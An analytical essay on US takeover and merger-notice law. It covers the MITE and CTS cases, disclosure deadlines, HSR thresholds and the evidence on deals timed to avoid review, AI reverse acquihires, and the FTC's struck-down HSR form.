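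The Secretary of State could also use the 20 days to call a hearing on whether the offer was fair. He had to call one if a majority of the target's outside directors asked, or if Illinois shareholders with 10% of the shares did. Managers often controlled that many shares themselves. The offer could not go ahead until the hearing ended, and the law set no deadline for that. The Secretary then had 15 days to decide, which he could extend as often as he liked. If he found the offer "inequitable", he had to block it nationwide. A bid therefore began under a notice-and-wait rule that cleared it by default, but the target's directors could move it into an approval process with no time limit.

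MITE, based in Connecticut, wanted to buy Chicago Rivet & Machine, an Illinois company. On 19 January 1979 it filed an offer with the SEC at $28 a share, about $4 above the market price, and sued to stop Illinois from enforcing its takeover law. Chicago Rivet tried to stop the bid under Pennsylvania's takeover law and failed. On 2 February a federal court temporarily barred Illinois from enforcing the law, and three days later MITE published its offer in the *Wall Street Journal*. The same day, Chicago Rivet offered its shareholders $30 a share for about 40% of the stock. It did not have to observe the Illinois law's 20-day wait, because the law exempted companies buying their own shares.

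The two companies then agreed to withdraw their offers, and MITE got 30 days to study Chicago Rivet's books and decide whether to offer $31. On 2 March it decided not to. The shareholders had seen two offers above the market price within a month, and neither went through. MITE may have decided against bidding because of something in the books, so the outcome doesn't prove that delay stopped the deal, but it shows how much can change in the 17 days between a bidder's first filing and its public offer.

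The Court agreed that the Illinois law could not stand, but the justices divided over the reasons.

| Why the Illinois law was invalid | Justices who agreed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Its burden on interstate commerce outweighed its local benefits | White, Burger, Powell, Stevens, O'Connor | Majority (5) |
| It directly regulated share sales outside Illinois | White, Burger, Stevens, O'Connor | Plurality (4) |
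| It conflicted with the Williams Act | White, Burger, Blackmun | Plurality (3) |

A plurality opinion lacks the support of a majority of the Court, and later courts do not have to follow its reasoning. The other three justices thought the Court should have dismissed the case as moot. Powell agreed that the case was moot, but he voted on the merits once a majority had decided to reach them.

The majority objected to the law's reach, because it let one state official stop shareholders across the country from selling at a higher price, even though 73% of Chicago Rivet's shareholders lived outside Illinois. The law gave Illinois shareholders little that the Williams Act did not already give them. The exemption for Chicago Rivet's own offer also made it hard to believe that the law was meant to protect shareholders.

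Only three justices objected to advance notice itself. Justice Byron White wrote for them that the 20 days gave managers "a powerful tool to combat tender offers" that Congress had deliberately withheld. Justice John Paul Stevens was not persuaded that Congress's decision to be neutral in its own law stopped states from helping managers. *MITE* is therefore weaker authority against advance notice than its result suggests.

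Lower courts struck down similar laws before and after *MITE*. *Anti-Takeover Legislation* lists a 1978 decision against Idaho's law and decisions from 1982 and 1983 against the laws of Missouri, Virginia and New Hampshire. The Supreme Court later reversed the Idaho decision on other grounds.

### Why Indiana's 50 days survived

Indiana took another approach in a law its governor signed on 4 March 1986. A buyer could still acquire shares that would take it past 20%, a third or half of the votes in an Indiana company, but those shares carried no votes unless the other shareholders agreed. The buyer could require the other shareholders to decide within 50 days if it paid for the meeting.

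Six days after the signing, Dynamics Corporation of America made a tender offer for a million shares of CTS, an Indiana company, which would have raised its stake from 9.6% to 27.5%. The law did not yet apply automatically, but boards could opt in early, and CTS's board did so 17 days after the bid. Dynamics sued. Two lower courts found the law unconstitutional, and the appeals court reasoned that 50 days was too long if Congress considered roughly a month long enough.

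The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987). Justice Powell wrote that the Indiana law would survive even if the *MITE* plurality had been right about the Williams Act. The law gave neither side a head start in talking to shareholders. Shareholders, not a state official, judged the price, and voting as a group protected them from the pressure to sell before everyone else did. Powell would not call the 50-day delay unreasonable, because it fell within the 60 days after which the Williams Act lets shareholders take back shares that the bidder has not yet bought.

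Powell also denied that the law imposed a 50-day wait. Federal rules allowed Dynamics to buy the shares after 20 business days, and it could make its offer conditional on the shares receiving voting rights. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because few bidders would pay for control before knowing whether they would get it, and a conditional offer gives rivals and managers the same 50 days to respond. Powell had better support when he pointed out that states had long allowed companies to delay a change of control, for instance by electing only some of their directors each year.

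Which companies each law covered also mattered. Illinois had regulated companies incorporated anywhere, as long as they had certain links to the state. Indiana regulated only the voting rights of corporations that were incorporated in Indiana and had a substantial number of shareholders there, so each company had only one state's law to follow.

The Court in *CTS* said there was little evidence that Indiana's law would reduce the number of successful takeovers, and that the law would be constitutional even if it did. The Court did not decide whether a 50-day delay is good policy.

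### States delay what happens after the purchase

New York had already found another way to discourage hostile bids. Under a law of December 1985, anyone who buys at least 20% of a company without its board's advance approval cannot merge with it for five years. During that time, the buyer also cannot sell, lease or mortgage the company's assets to itself or anyone else as part of such a combination. This is a serious obstacle for a bidder that has borrowed the purchase price and needs those assets to repay the loan, because it can buy the shares in a month but may have to wait five years to use the assets.

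Companies facing takeovers wanted these laws, as an earlier New York bill shows. In 1985, Ted Turner was trying to take over the broadcaster CBS. According to Schumann, CBS lobbied to have the bill changed so that it would cover Turner's existing bid. The legislature passed the bill by a large majority, but Governor Mario Cuomo vetoed it, partly because it could have punished people for bids they had made before it became law. He then proposed the law that New York adopted.

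Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, followed in 1988. Section 203 of its General Corporation Law generally stops a shareholder who acquires 15% of a company from merging with it for three years. The ban does not apply if the board approved the merger or the share purchase beforehand, or if the purchase that takes the buyer past 15% leaves it with at least 85% of the voting shares, not counting some insiders' shares. After crossing 15%, the buyer can still merge early if the board and the holders of two-thirds of the other shares agree. A very popular offer can therefore succeed despite the board's opposition, but a bidder that ends up with 60% of the shares has to negotiate or wait.

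*Are Hostile Takeovers Different?*, written during the merger boom of the 1980s, reported that federal lawmakers, like the states, were considering ways to make hostile takeovers harder.

These laws mainly make bidders negotiate with the board, which is useful if the directors will hold out for a better price and harmful if they mostly want to keep their jobs. The laws do little to help authorities or shareholders study an offer.

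### What delay did to prices and the number of bids

Jarrell and Bradley tested their argument by comparing tender offers from before and after the Williams Act, and offers with and without state regulation. They measured the premium, the amount by which the offer exceeded the market price. Schumann reports that they found significantly higher premiums after the federal law and that state laws raised premiums by "another 20 percent". In 1986 Guerin-Calvert, McGuckin and Warren-Boulton looked at the question again and found effects of similar size. They also found that regulation had made competing bids for a company much more common.

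Higher premiums alone cannot settle the argument with Bebchuk, because delay may also reduce the number of offers. Suppose that without delay, ten companies in every hundred receive an offer at a 30% premium, for an average gain of 3% across all hundred. If delay raises the premium to 50%, shareholders as a group break even with six offers and lose with fewer. Both studies covered only attempted takeovers, so they do not measure how many bids delay prevented.

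Schumann, an economist at the FTC, tried to avoid this problem by studying companies that might become targets. He measured how the share prices of 94 companies covered by New York's law changed when Cuomo announced his bill. Prices fell by nearly 1%, a total loss of about $1.2 billion, which suggests that investors didn't expect higher premiums to outweigh lost bids.

This is better evidence about the net effect, because investors had to weigh the gains and losses together. But a fall of 1% is small, and other news can move share prices too. The law's five-year merger ban was also far harsher than a 20-day notice period, and may deter many bidders who would be willing to wait 20 days. Share prices also leave out any benefit to employees, whom the law's supporters said it would protect.

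In *The rise in takeover premiums*, Nathan and O'Keefe (1989) concluded that the Williams Act did not explain the increase in premiums and that something had probably happened across the capital markets. Average premiums from 1974 to 1985 were about double those from 1963 to 1973, but the increase came in 1973 and 1974, at least five years after the Act. Premiums also rose in mergers and in companies' offers for their own shares.

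The timing fits the state laws better, since 35 states passed theirs in the decade after 1968. Those laws might even have raised merger premiums, because managers who can block a tender offer can demand more in a negotiation. But they do not easily explain why companies paid more in purchases of their own shares, which Illinois exempted. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore probably overstates the effect of regulation. The finding about competing bidders is somewhat more convincing, because it concerns behaviour that delay would be expected to cause. None of this research measured how many bids a short notice period prevents.

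### Ten days to disclose a large stake

A buyer can also build up a stake quietly on the stock market before making any offer. The Williams Act requires investors who pass a certain share of a company, and who may want to influence who controls it, to file a public form called Schedule 13D. The threshold was 10% at first, and Congress lowered it to 5% in 1970. For more than 50 years, investors had ten days after crossing it to file. The Act imposes no waiting period on these purchases, so investors could keep buying in the meantime.

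In October 2023 the SEC cut the ten days to five business days, using a power Congress had given it after the 2008 financial crisis. Gensler (2023), the agency's chair at the time, called the old deadlines "antiquated" in *Statement On Final Rules Regarding Beneficial Ownership*. He argued that news that someone wants control of a company can move its share price, so anyone who sells during the window lacks information the buyer has. Markets had also become much faster since 1968.

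Bloomberg's *Activist Hedge Funds Get Less Time to Disclose 5%-Plus Stakes* (2023) described the new deadline as half the old one, but investors lost only about three days, because five business days usually take up seven calendar days. Private funds still objected that the change would make it harder for them to hold boards and executives to account.

Lucian Bebchuk and Robert Jackson had set out the reasoning behind that objection in *The Law and Economics of Blockholder Disclosure* (2012). An investor who pushes managers to do better pays the whole cost of the campaign, but every shareholder benefits. Its reward comes from the shares it bought before the price rose. If it has to disclose its stake sooner, it buys fewer shares at the old price, so fewer investors will find it worthwhile to monitor managers.

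Suppose Birch has 100 million shares trading at $40. Cedar, an investment fund, believes that a campaign costing $25 million would raise their value to $44. With the longer window, Cedar buys 8 million shares at an average of $40.50. It gains $28 million when the campaign succeeds, or $3 million after costs. With the shorter window, it has bought only 6 million shares when it has to file, and the price jumps to $43. Even if it buys the other 2 million at that price, it gains only $23 million, less than the campaign would cost. So Cedar doesn't invest, and the owners of the other 92 million shares miss out on $4 a share, or $368 million.

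Cedar's $28 million, though, would have come from the people who sold to it at $40.50 without knowing about the campaign, which is the unfairness Gensler had in mind. If the campaign had cost only $20 million, Cedar would have gone ahead under either deadline, and earlier disclosure would have given more of the gain to the sellers at no cost to the other shareholders. The overall effect of a shorter deadline depends on how many campaigns it would make unprofitable, and a cut of about three days would probably do that to only a few.

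Bebchuk's defense of secrecy here is compatible with his 1982 defense of delay. A takeover bidder often wants to buy out all the shareholders, so the price it pays is all they will get, and an auction helps them. An investor like Cedar leaves most shareholders with their shares, and they benefit if it succeeds, so they have more reason to let it buy cheaply, although those who sell to it that week do not.

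## Deciding who must give notice

An investor has to disclose a stake once it passes 5% of a company's shares, whatever the shares cost. Whether the HSR Act covers a deal, by contrast, depends mainly on the price. Companies know what they are paying, so they can usually tell for themselves whether they have to file. But price is a poor guide to harm, because even a small purchase, such as a single clinic, can end competition in a small town. Companies can also sometimes adjust the price or form of a deal to stay outside the Act.

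### The size tests

The Act combines a test of the deal's value with a test of the companies' size. The table shows the 2026 figures, from Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026).

| Value of the deal | Do the companies have to file? |
|---|---|
| $133.9 million or less | No |
| More than $133.9 million, up to $535.5 million | Generally only if one side has at least $267.8 million in assets or annual sales and the other has at least $26.8 million |
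| More than $535.5 million | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

Suppose Alder has annual sales of $2 billion and Birch has $90 million. If Alder buys Birch for $120 million, neither company has to file, but both do if the price is $300 million. Elm, a start-up, has a design for a much better dialysis machine, but only $3 million in sales and few assets in its accounts. Alder could buy Elm for $500 million without either company giving notice, although Elm may be a more dangerous competitor than Birch. Wollmann points out in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that accounts often leave out patents and trade secrets. The effective threshold for a company whose value lies mostly in its ideas is therefore about four times the headline figure.

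Congress set the main threshold at $50 million in an amendment that took effect in 2001. Since 2005 it has changed every year in line with gross national product, a measure of the size of the economy. Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 figure as $126.4 million, so the latest rise was about 6%. According to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026), the new figure applies to deals closing on or after 17 February 2026. The threshold usually outpaces inflation because gross national product grows with output as well as prices.

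An FTC analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service suggests that 15 to 20% of deals in the United States are reportable. If that share held in fiscal year 2025, when companies reported 2,006 deals, roughly 8,000 to 11,000 others did not have to be reported. The agencies can also sue over unreported deals, but they have to find out about them first.

### What companies did when the threshold rose

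Before the 2001 amendment, companies had to give notice of most deals worth more than $15 million. The amendment raised the threshold to $50 million, which cut notifications by 70%. The legal test for mergers stayed the same, so a $30 million merger of two competitors was as lawful or unlawful as before, but the agencies were less likely to hear about it. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the amendment to measure how much companies' behaviour depends on having to give notice.

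He sorted about 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011 by size and by whether the two companies had the same four-digit industry code, which he used as a sign that they competed. Deals above $50 million needed notice throughout the period, so they served as a comparison group. A recession or stock market boom that changed the number of mergers should have affected these larger deals too.

Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero. Same-industry mergers rose sharply among those deals but not among the larger ones, and mergers across industries did not rise in the same way. The estimated increase was 324 same-industry mergers a year, about a tenth of all mergers in an average year of the sample. The companies bought in these extra deals over ten years had combined revenue of more than $50 billion. The estimates barely changed when the *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*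 (Wollmann 2018) left out software companies or deals worth more than $150 million. Wollmann's count of investigations is partly a guess, because he had no FTC figure for investigations of unreported deals and doubled the Justice Department's instead. The fall is so large that a better count would probably still show it.

Avoiding scrutiny explains the surge in mergers between competitors better than saving a $45,000 filing fee and a month's wait. Companies in different industries could make the same savings, but their mergers didn't surge. Competitors had more to gain from the exemption because they were more likely to face an investigation. It is harder to tell whether the scrutiny would have been justified. The data cannot show what the companies were thinking, and some may have expected the agencies to block their mergers, while others may have had harmless ones in mind.

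Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, pressed this point, noting that industry codes are far broader than the markets that antitrust cases concern. Under these codes, two funeral homes a thousand miles apart would count as competitors. He cites a review of 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s, in 52 of which the industry was at least 100 times the apparent size of the affected market. The agencies also blocked so few mergers, on average 13 a year before the change and nine after, that one can't tell from the data whether the exemption let through deals they would have stopped. Wollmann himself wrote that his findings did not favour one threshold over another. Stapp was right that the study didn't measure harm, but the broad codes are a less serious problem than he suggests, because they were equally broad before 2001 and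 cannot explain a sudden jump.

*How to Get Away with Merger*, a later study by Wollmann, examines kidney dialysis clinics. Patients need treatment several times a week and go to a clinic nearby, so a market may consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each. The government sets most prices, so clinics compete on quality. These conditions let Wollmann follow about 4,000 changes of ownership between 1996 and 2017, only half of them reportable, and see what happened to the patients.

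The FTC required the sale of the clinic in close to 90% of reportable purchases that would have left a local market highly concentrated. For exempt purchases the rate stayed near zero, even when the buyer acquired its only local competitor. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, the share of patients surviving fell two percentage points from a base of 86%, and the share hospitalized rose four points from a base of 64%. These figures are adjusted for how ill the patients were.

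This is the best evidence that a size threshold can let harmful mergers through. Dialysis is an unusually clear case because its markets are local, its prices are fixed and its outcome is measurable, so the result may not carry over to software or machine tools. But the result doesn't depend on anyone's intent, since a chain that bought small clinics one at a time had no need to disguise its purchases when each was already far below the threshold.

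Companies may also have tried to keep exempt deals quiet. The price was never made public in 60% of the about 123,000 mergers completed between 1994 and 2011. After 2001, the number of these mergers grew by nearly 50% relative to mergers with a published price, and those between companies in the same industry grew fastest. Law firms had been warning clients that an announcement could alert the authorities to an exempt deal. Wollmann inferred some of the undisclosed prices from companies' annual accounts. Most were between $10 million and $100 million, so the majority of those deals would have needed notice under the original Act. Barrios and Wollmann (2022) estimate in *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* that undisclosed mergers from 2002 to 2016 were worth $2.3 trillion in total. Companies have ordinary reasons to keep a price private, such as not wanting the next seller to know what they are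 willing to pay, but those reasons also existed before 2001.

### Deals just below the line

If companies lower their prices to avoid filing, there should be more deals than expected just under the threshold. Wollmann did not test for this after the 2001 change because people favor round numbers anyway. His data contained 293 deals at exactly $50 million and between five and ten in each of the nearby $100,000 bands he checked, so a cluster at $50 million would have been weak evidence that companies were avoiding filing.

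The yearly adjustments make the test more useful, since few people would otherwise choose a price of $126.4 million. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) examined American deals from 2001 to 2019 and found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. The cluster moved with the threshold, and there was no cluster in hotels and real estate, which are exempt at any price, or at the following year's threshold.

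They also found that deals just below the threshold were more likely to include an earnout, a promise to pay more later if the business does well, which may help keep the price down. Suppose Alder pays $125 million for a company now and up to $20 million over the next three years. Alder's managers have to estimate what the later payments are worth, and a cautious estimate keeps the deal under $133.9 million. Buyers in these deals also paid lower premiums for private companies, and they more often paid in cash and kept the target's chief executive on. So the target's managers may have received some of what its shareholders gave up.

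Each of these terms has innocent uses, and no single contract shows that a company set out to avoid filing. But the moving cluster is much harder to explain any other way, so some companies almost certainly were avoiding it. It is less certain that they were hiding harmful mergers. Industry profit margins rose by 1.1 percentage points after same-industry deals just below the line, relative to margins after deals just above it, which is suggestive. The evidence on consumer prices is much weaker because it comes from three acquisitions, only one of which was just below the line.

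The number of suspicious deals is also small. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* estimates that reviewing them would have added 4 to 6% to the number of second requests, or two or three a year at recent rates. It notes that Wollmann's dialysis research found no cluster of deals below the threshold. Most deals that escape review seem to do so because they are small, not because the parties adjusted the price.

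Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, studied a more specific motive. A company with a profitable drug may buy a start-up to shut down its work on a rival drug. In 2013 Questcor, which had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug used to treat infantile spasms, bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor and did not develop it. The FTC later sued.

The three economists followed more than 16,000 drug projects through changes of ownership. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had, or was developing, a drug that treated the same kind of disease in the same way. Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue after the purchase than other acquired projects. The gap was concentrated where the buyer faced few competitors or its own patent had years to run, which is when a new rival would cost it most. They estimated that 5.3 to 7.4% of the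 acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions.

Drug start-ups usually have too few assets to meet the size-of-company test, so their buyers usually have to give notice only above the higher threshold, now $535.5 million. Only purchases of overlapping projects bunched just below the threshold. Of all the projects bought for up to 5% less than the threshold, 1.8% reached the market, compared with 9.1% of those bought for up to 5% more. There was no significant difference around an invented threshold a quarter lower.

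The difference in launches is striking but seems to rest on very few cases. The published percentages fit groups of 56 and 66 projects, which would mean one launch in one group and six in the other. The bunching and the larger study of abandoned projects are stronger evidence.

The economists did not read the buyers' internal documents, and they say they inferred a motive they couldn't observe from what happened to the drugs. *Killing Innovation*, a law review article, lists other reasons to drop an overlapping drug, such as a problem with the whole class of drugs or a better use for the start-up's assets. Cunningham and her co-authors tested several of these. The pattern held for start-ups with only one drug, so buyers were not just picking the best of several. The buyers' later drugs were no more chemically similar to the dropped drugs than their earlier ones were, and only 22% of the start-ups'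 inventors moved to the buyer. These results make suppression the most likely explanation for the overall pattern, but they can't identify which purchases were killer acquisitions. A ban could also discourage people from founding drug start-ups, because the hope of selling to a large company is one reason they do so.

### Licences and job offers

AI companies have made very large deals without filing. They hire a start-up's leading staff and buy a licence to its technology, but leave the company itself in place. Lawyers call this a reverse acquihire, after the older "acquihire", in which a company bought a start-up mainly for its employees.

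Microsoft used this approach in March 2024, when it hired two founders and most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and licensed its models. In August 2024 Google did something similar with Character.AI, a chatbot company whose founders had worked at Google. In June 2025 Meta instead bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, for about $14 billion and hired Scale's chief executive.

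The largest of the four was Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip technology, according to Mondaq's *When Is A Transaction That Avoids HSR A Transaction For Avoidance?* Groq's founder, its president and its core engineers took jobs at Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. Groq still runs a cloud service and can license the same technology to others.

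None of this fits the Act's categories easily. Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry* explains that the Act covers acquisitions of assets, voting shares and controlling interests in businesses that are not corporations. Meta's shares were non-voting, so they fall outside the second category. The FTC office that administers the rules has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, whatever it costs, and hiring people does not require notice either.

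Nvidia and Groq did not file. There is no public record that Microsoft, Google or Meta filed for the other deals, and the structure of each gave the buyer grounds not to. (Filings are confidential, so the lack of a record isn't proof.)

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, whose website hosts open AI models and datasets, shows how the form of a deal can affect whether the buyer must give notice. Nvidia confirmed the purchase, which was still pending, on 3 September 2026 for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). Nvidia is buying the company itself, so it has to file and wait unless an exemption applies. Even if both companies had filed on 3 September, the initial waiting period would have lasted until 5 October, and a second request of average length would delay the agencies' decision until about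 June 2027. The Groq deal cost over 50% more and involved a more direct competitor, yet it took effect without advance review.

### How the FTC has responded

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that acqui-hiring had "become a big enough deal" for the agency to examine closely. He said no single rule could settle when such deals need notice, but the agency might issue guidance in the coming months. Another commissioner, Mark Meador, worried that companies were hiring people to keep them from rivals, calling this "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector* reports that the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division called these deals a "red flag".

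On 19 March, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive suggesting that the Groq deal may have broken the HSR rules. They argued that Groq's licence would be worth less to other companies now that the engineers who could improve the chips worked for Nvidia. Six days later the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public whether they should change the rules to cover acquihires, reverse acquihires and some sales of non-exclusive licences.

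The FTC has told a court that it expects to propose a new rule by the end of 2026, according to Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026). The proposal may or may not cover hiring deals, and it would bind no one until the agency finalised it. The agency's earlier overhaul of the form, since struck down by a court, took 16 months from proposal to final rule. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) noted in February that there had been little public guidance or litigation on hiring deals, and questioned whether an administration that favours lighter regulation of AI would bring cases.

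### Lower thresholds, tests of substance and call-in powers

The simplest way to catch more deals is to lower the threshold. Wollmann estimated that requiring notice of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits, mostly from longer lives, for $10 million in extra agency costs. The agency costs are low partly because companies would not propose mergers they expected the FTC to block. He does not count what companies would spend on filing, but he suggests a much shorter form for small deals.

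He concludes that the agencies lack timely information more than anything else. That seems to conflict with signs that they can closely study only a few dozen deals a year. The explanation may be that dialysis mergers are easy to judge. Staff can count the clinics in each town and require the buyer to sell some, which takes much less work than predicting the future of a drug or a chip. If every American deal needed notice, the agencies would receive five to seven times as many filings, and most would be harder to assess than a clinic purchase. A lower threshold for industries with small local markets seems easier to justify. California, Oregon, New York and Illinois already have notice and review programmes for health care deals. Washington and Colorado also require companies in many industries to give the state a copy of their federal filing, but this doesn't reveal deals that need no federal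 filing.

Whether a deal requires notice also depends on how the rules count its price. In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to list a decade of unreported acquisitions. Some of those deals would have required notice if the thresholds had counted debt, deferred pay and later payments to the sellers. Counting the maximum possible earnout would make it harder to stay below the threshold, but companies would then have to file for some deals whose final price never reaches it.

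No price threshold would have made the Groq deal reportable, because its price was not the obstacle, but a test of the deal's substance might have. HSR Rule 801.90 already requires the agencies to ignore any device that companies use to avoid filing and to look at what the deal actually does. The agencies have seldom enforced the rule, and mostly in clear cases. An article on Mondaq argues that it should not apply to hiring-and-licensing deals unless there is some subterfuge and the deal's form has no economic substance. On that reading, Nvidia has a good defence, since it did receive a licence and Groq still operates.

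The FTC could instead change what counts as an acquisition. For example, a rule might require notice when a company pays more than $133.9 million for a licence and hires over half of the licensor's engineers within a year. Companies could check in advance whether such a rule applied to them, but they could also avoid it by hiring only 49% of the engineers. A general test of a deal's substance is harder to evade, but it leaves honest companies unsure whether they have to wait. The best arrangement is probably to adopt a specific rule and use Rule 801.90 against companies that structure deals to stay below the thresholds.

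The third option is a call-in power, which lets an authority demand a review of a deal that did not require notice. American agencies can investigate and sue over unreported deals, but an investigation alone does not stop the companies from completing the deal. The European Union tried to go further by using Article 22 of its merger regulation, which lets a member state ask the European Commission to review a deal that affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition. In March 2021 the Commission began encouraging such requests even for deals below every national threshold.

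Illumina's purchase of Grail tested whether the European Commission could review a deal that fell below European filing thresholds. Illumina makes DNA-sequencing machines, and Grail develops blood tests for cancer. The companies had to file in the United States because the price was about $7 billion. European thresholds depend mainly on sales, and Grail had none in Europe, but France and several other countries referred the deal to the Commission anyway. Illumina completed the purchase in August 2021, during the review. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2022 and later fined Illumina €432 million for closing early. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission never had the power to review the deal, because member states could not refer a deal that their own laws gave them no authority to examine. The ruling undid the prohibition and the fine, but Illumina had already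 separated from Grail three months earlier.

The Court left room for call-in powers that a legislature has clearly granted, so a country that wants to refer such deals can give its own authority the right to review them. The law would need a deadline for calling a deal in, so that buyers would know when they were safe from review. The authority would also have to hear about the deal, which is a serious weakness for small purchases at undisclosed prices but matters less for the big AI deals, which the companies announced themselves. Even then, if a company can announce a deal and move the engineers to their new jobs on the same day, a call-in the following week comes too late to keep the two teams apart. An authority might later cancel the licence, but it could hardly order the engineers to go back.

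## Deciding what the notice contains and who may read it

Someone has to decide how much companies must tell the authority about a reportable deal. Staff may have only 30 days to review it, and a short notice gives them very few facts to work with. A longer notice helps with the deals that need study, but every company has to prepare it, including those in the 92% of deals that prompt no questions. The FTC used a much longer HSR form from February 2025 until March 2026, when a court ruling against it took effect.

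### The old form and the new one

The FTC wrote the first form in 1978 and changed it little for 46 years. Companies described themselves and the deal, attached financial reports and any studies of the acquisition, and broke down their revenue by industry. If both companies earned revenue in the same industry, they also had to say where they earned it, and the buyer had to list its recent acquisitions in that industry.

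In June 2023 the FTC proposed adding 34 categories of information to the premerger notice. It received about 721 comments and cut the list to about 20. All five commissioners voted for the final version in October 2024, including the Republican who now chairs the agency. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2024) explains the changes.

The main addition was a set of written explanations. Companies had to say why they were doing the deal, and describe any products on which they competed and any supplies that one sold to the other or to the other's competitors. They also had to hand over the lead deal manager's documents about competition and some of their ordinary business plans and reports. Other items covered the buyer's ownership and directors, other contracts between the companies, and large defence contracts. Congress had required one of the items,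 on subsidies from certain foreign governments. The FTC dropped its proposals to collect drafts of deal documents, data on employees and lists of the messaging systems each company used.

Suppose Alder offers $600 million for Elm, the start-up with a better dialysis machine and $3 million in sales. On the old form, Elm's revenue would make it look like a trivial competitor. Alder would also have to submit any study written for its directors, and staff might learn more from that, but they would not see a study that reached only the manager running the deal. On the new form, Alder would have to submit that study too and describe the competition between the two companies' machines.

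### Thirty days with a thin file

The FTC argued that staff spent much of the initial waiting period finding out basic facts that the companies already knew. Staff had to call customers and competitors, search public sources and ask the companies for voluntary answers. The FTC said these answers were often late or incomplete, and that companies had an "overwhelming incentive" to start with whatever made the deal look harmless.

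In fiscal years 2018 to 2022, companies withdrew and refiled their notices in 546 deals, and the agencies never issued a second request in 365 of those. So about 73 deals a year waited an extra month and turned out not to need a close investigation. The FTC thought better first filings would spare many of them the delay.

This is a reasonable argument, but it concerns few deals. Companies reported about 2,500 a year in that period, so the 73 were about 3% of the total. A longer form would not have helped all of them, since some withdrew because staff needed time to think.

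### What the extra pages cost

The old form took an average of 37 hours to complete. To estimate the extra work, the FTC surveyed 15 lawyers from its own staff and the Justice Department who had recently prepared filings in private practice. From their answers, it estimated an average of 68 more hours, for a total of 105. The increase ranged from 10 hours for a target in the simplest deals to 121 for a buyer that competed with its target or had a supply relationship with it.

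At $583 an hour for executives and lawyers, 68 hours cost $39,644 per filing. There were 3,515 filings in fiscal year 2023, which brings the total to $139.3 million a year. Both sides of a deal usually file, so the added cost is about $79,000 per deal, or 0.06% of the price of the smallest deal that currently needs notice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that sued to stop the form, thought this was far too low. It estimated that the original proposal would add 242 hours to the average deal, compared with the FTC's estimate of 107. If the FTC underestimated the hours for the final version by the same proportion, the yearly cost would be about $315 million. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since the FTC surveyed people who worked for the agencies that wanted the form and the Chamber was campaigning against it.

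Even the higher figure could be worth paying. If a merger raised prices by 5% in a market with $3 billion in annual sales, customers would pay an extra $150 million a year. By the FTC's cost estimate, the form would pay for itself if it stopped one such merger a year. If its only benefit were to spare 73 harmless deals a month's wait, it would cost $1.9 million per deal. The case for the form depends on whether it would catch harmful mergers that the old form missed.

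### The Texas ruling

Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck the form down on 12 February 2026. The HSR Act lets the FTC demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal may be illegal. The court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) held that this wording requires a rule's benefits to "reasonably outweigh" its costs. The judge relied mainly on a 2023 appeals court decision about fishing boats. The government had ordered the boats' owners to install $3,000 tracking devices, although it already had the same information from other reports.

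The FTC's lawyers could not name any illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have prevented. The agency called this test "insanely lofty". It had explained in the rule that finding the mergers it had missed would require investigating completed deals, which would take staff away from new ones.

The agency has a point, because nobody keeps a list of harmful mergers that escaped notice. But it had also said it compared its files from past investigations with the companies' original filings and found information that would have changed its decisions. If so, it should have been able to describe a few of those cases, even without naming the companies, but the judge noted that it gave no specifics.

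The two sides also disagreed about a 2023 study of hospital mergers by Keith Brand and colleagues, two of them FTC economists. Among reported mergers, average prices rose most after those granted early termination by the agencies. The FTC inferred that the filings had failed to alert its staff. Judge Kernodle replied that the old form had worked, because the agency had issued second requests in the problematic mergers but then lacked the resources or evidence to stop them. His reply doesn't address the mergers that the agencies released early. The FTC's inference is also weak, because the study did not test the form, and staff may have misjudged deals despite having enough information.

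The judge's other main objection was that everyone had to pay for information that would help with only 8% of deals. The FTC had tried to limit this problem by asking for more information from companies that competed with each other. At $583 an hour, the extra work would have cost from about $5,800 for the simplest filings to $70,500 for the most complicated. The average therefore overstates what companies in many harmless deals would have paid, but the FTC still had to show that even these smaller costs would produce something useful.

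He also faulted the agency for dismissing cheaper alternatives, such as voluntary requests and narrower second requests. The FTC had called second requests extremely costly, citing a 2014 estimate of $4.3 million and 7.9 extra months on average. If $4.3 million is the cost per deal, the longer form would have to prevent about 32 second requests a year for those savings alone to cover its cost. The agencies issued only 41 in fiscal year 2025.

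### Where the form stands now

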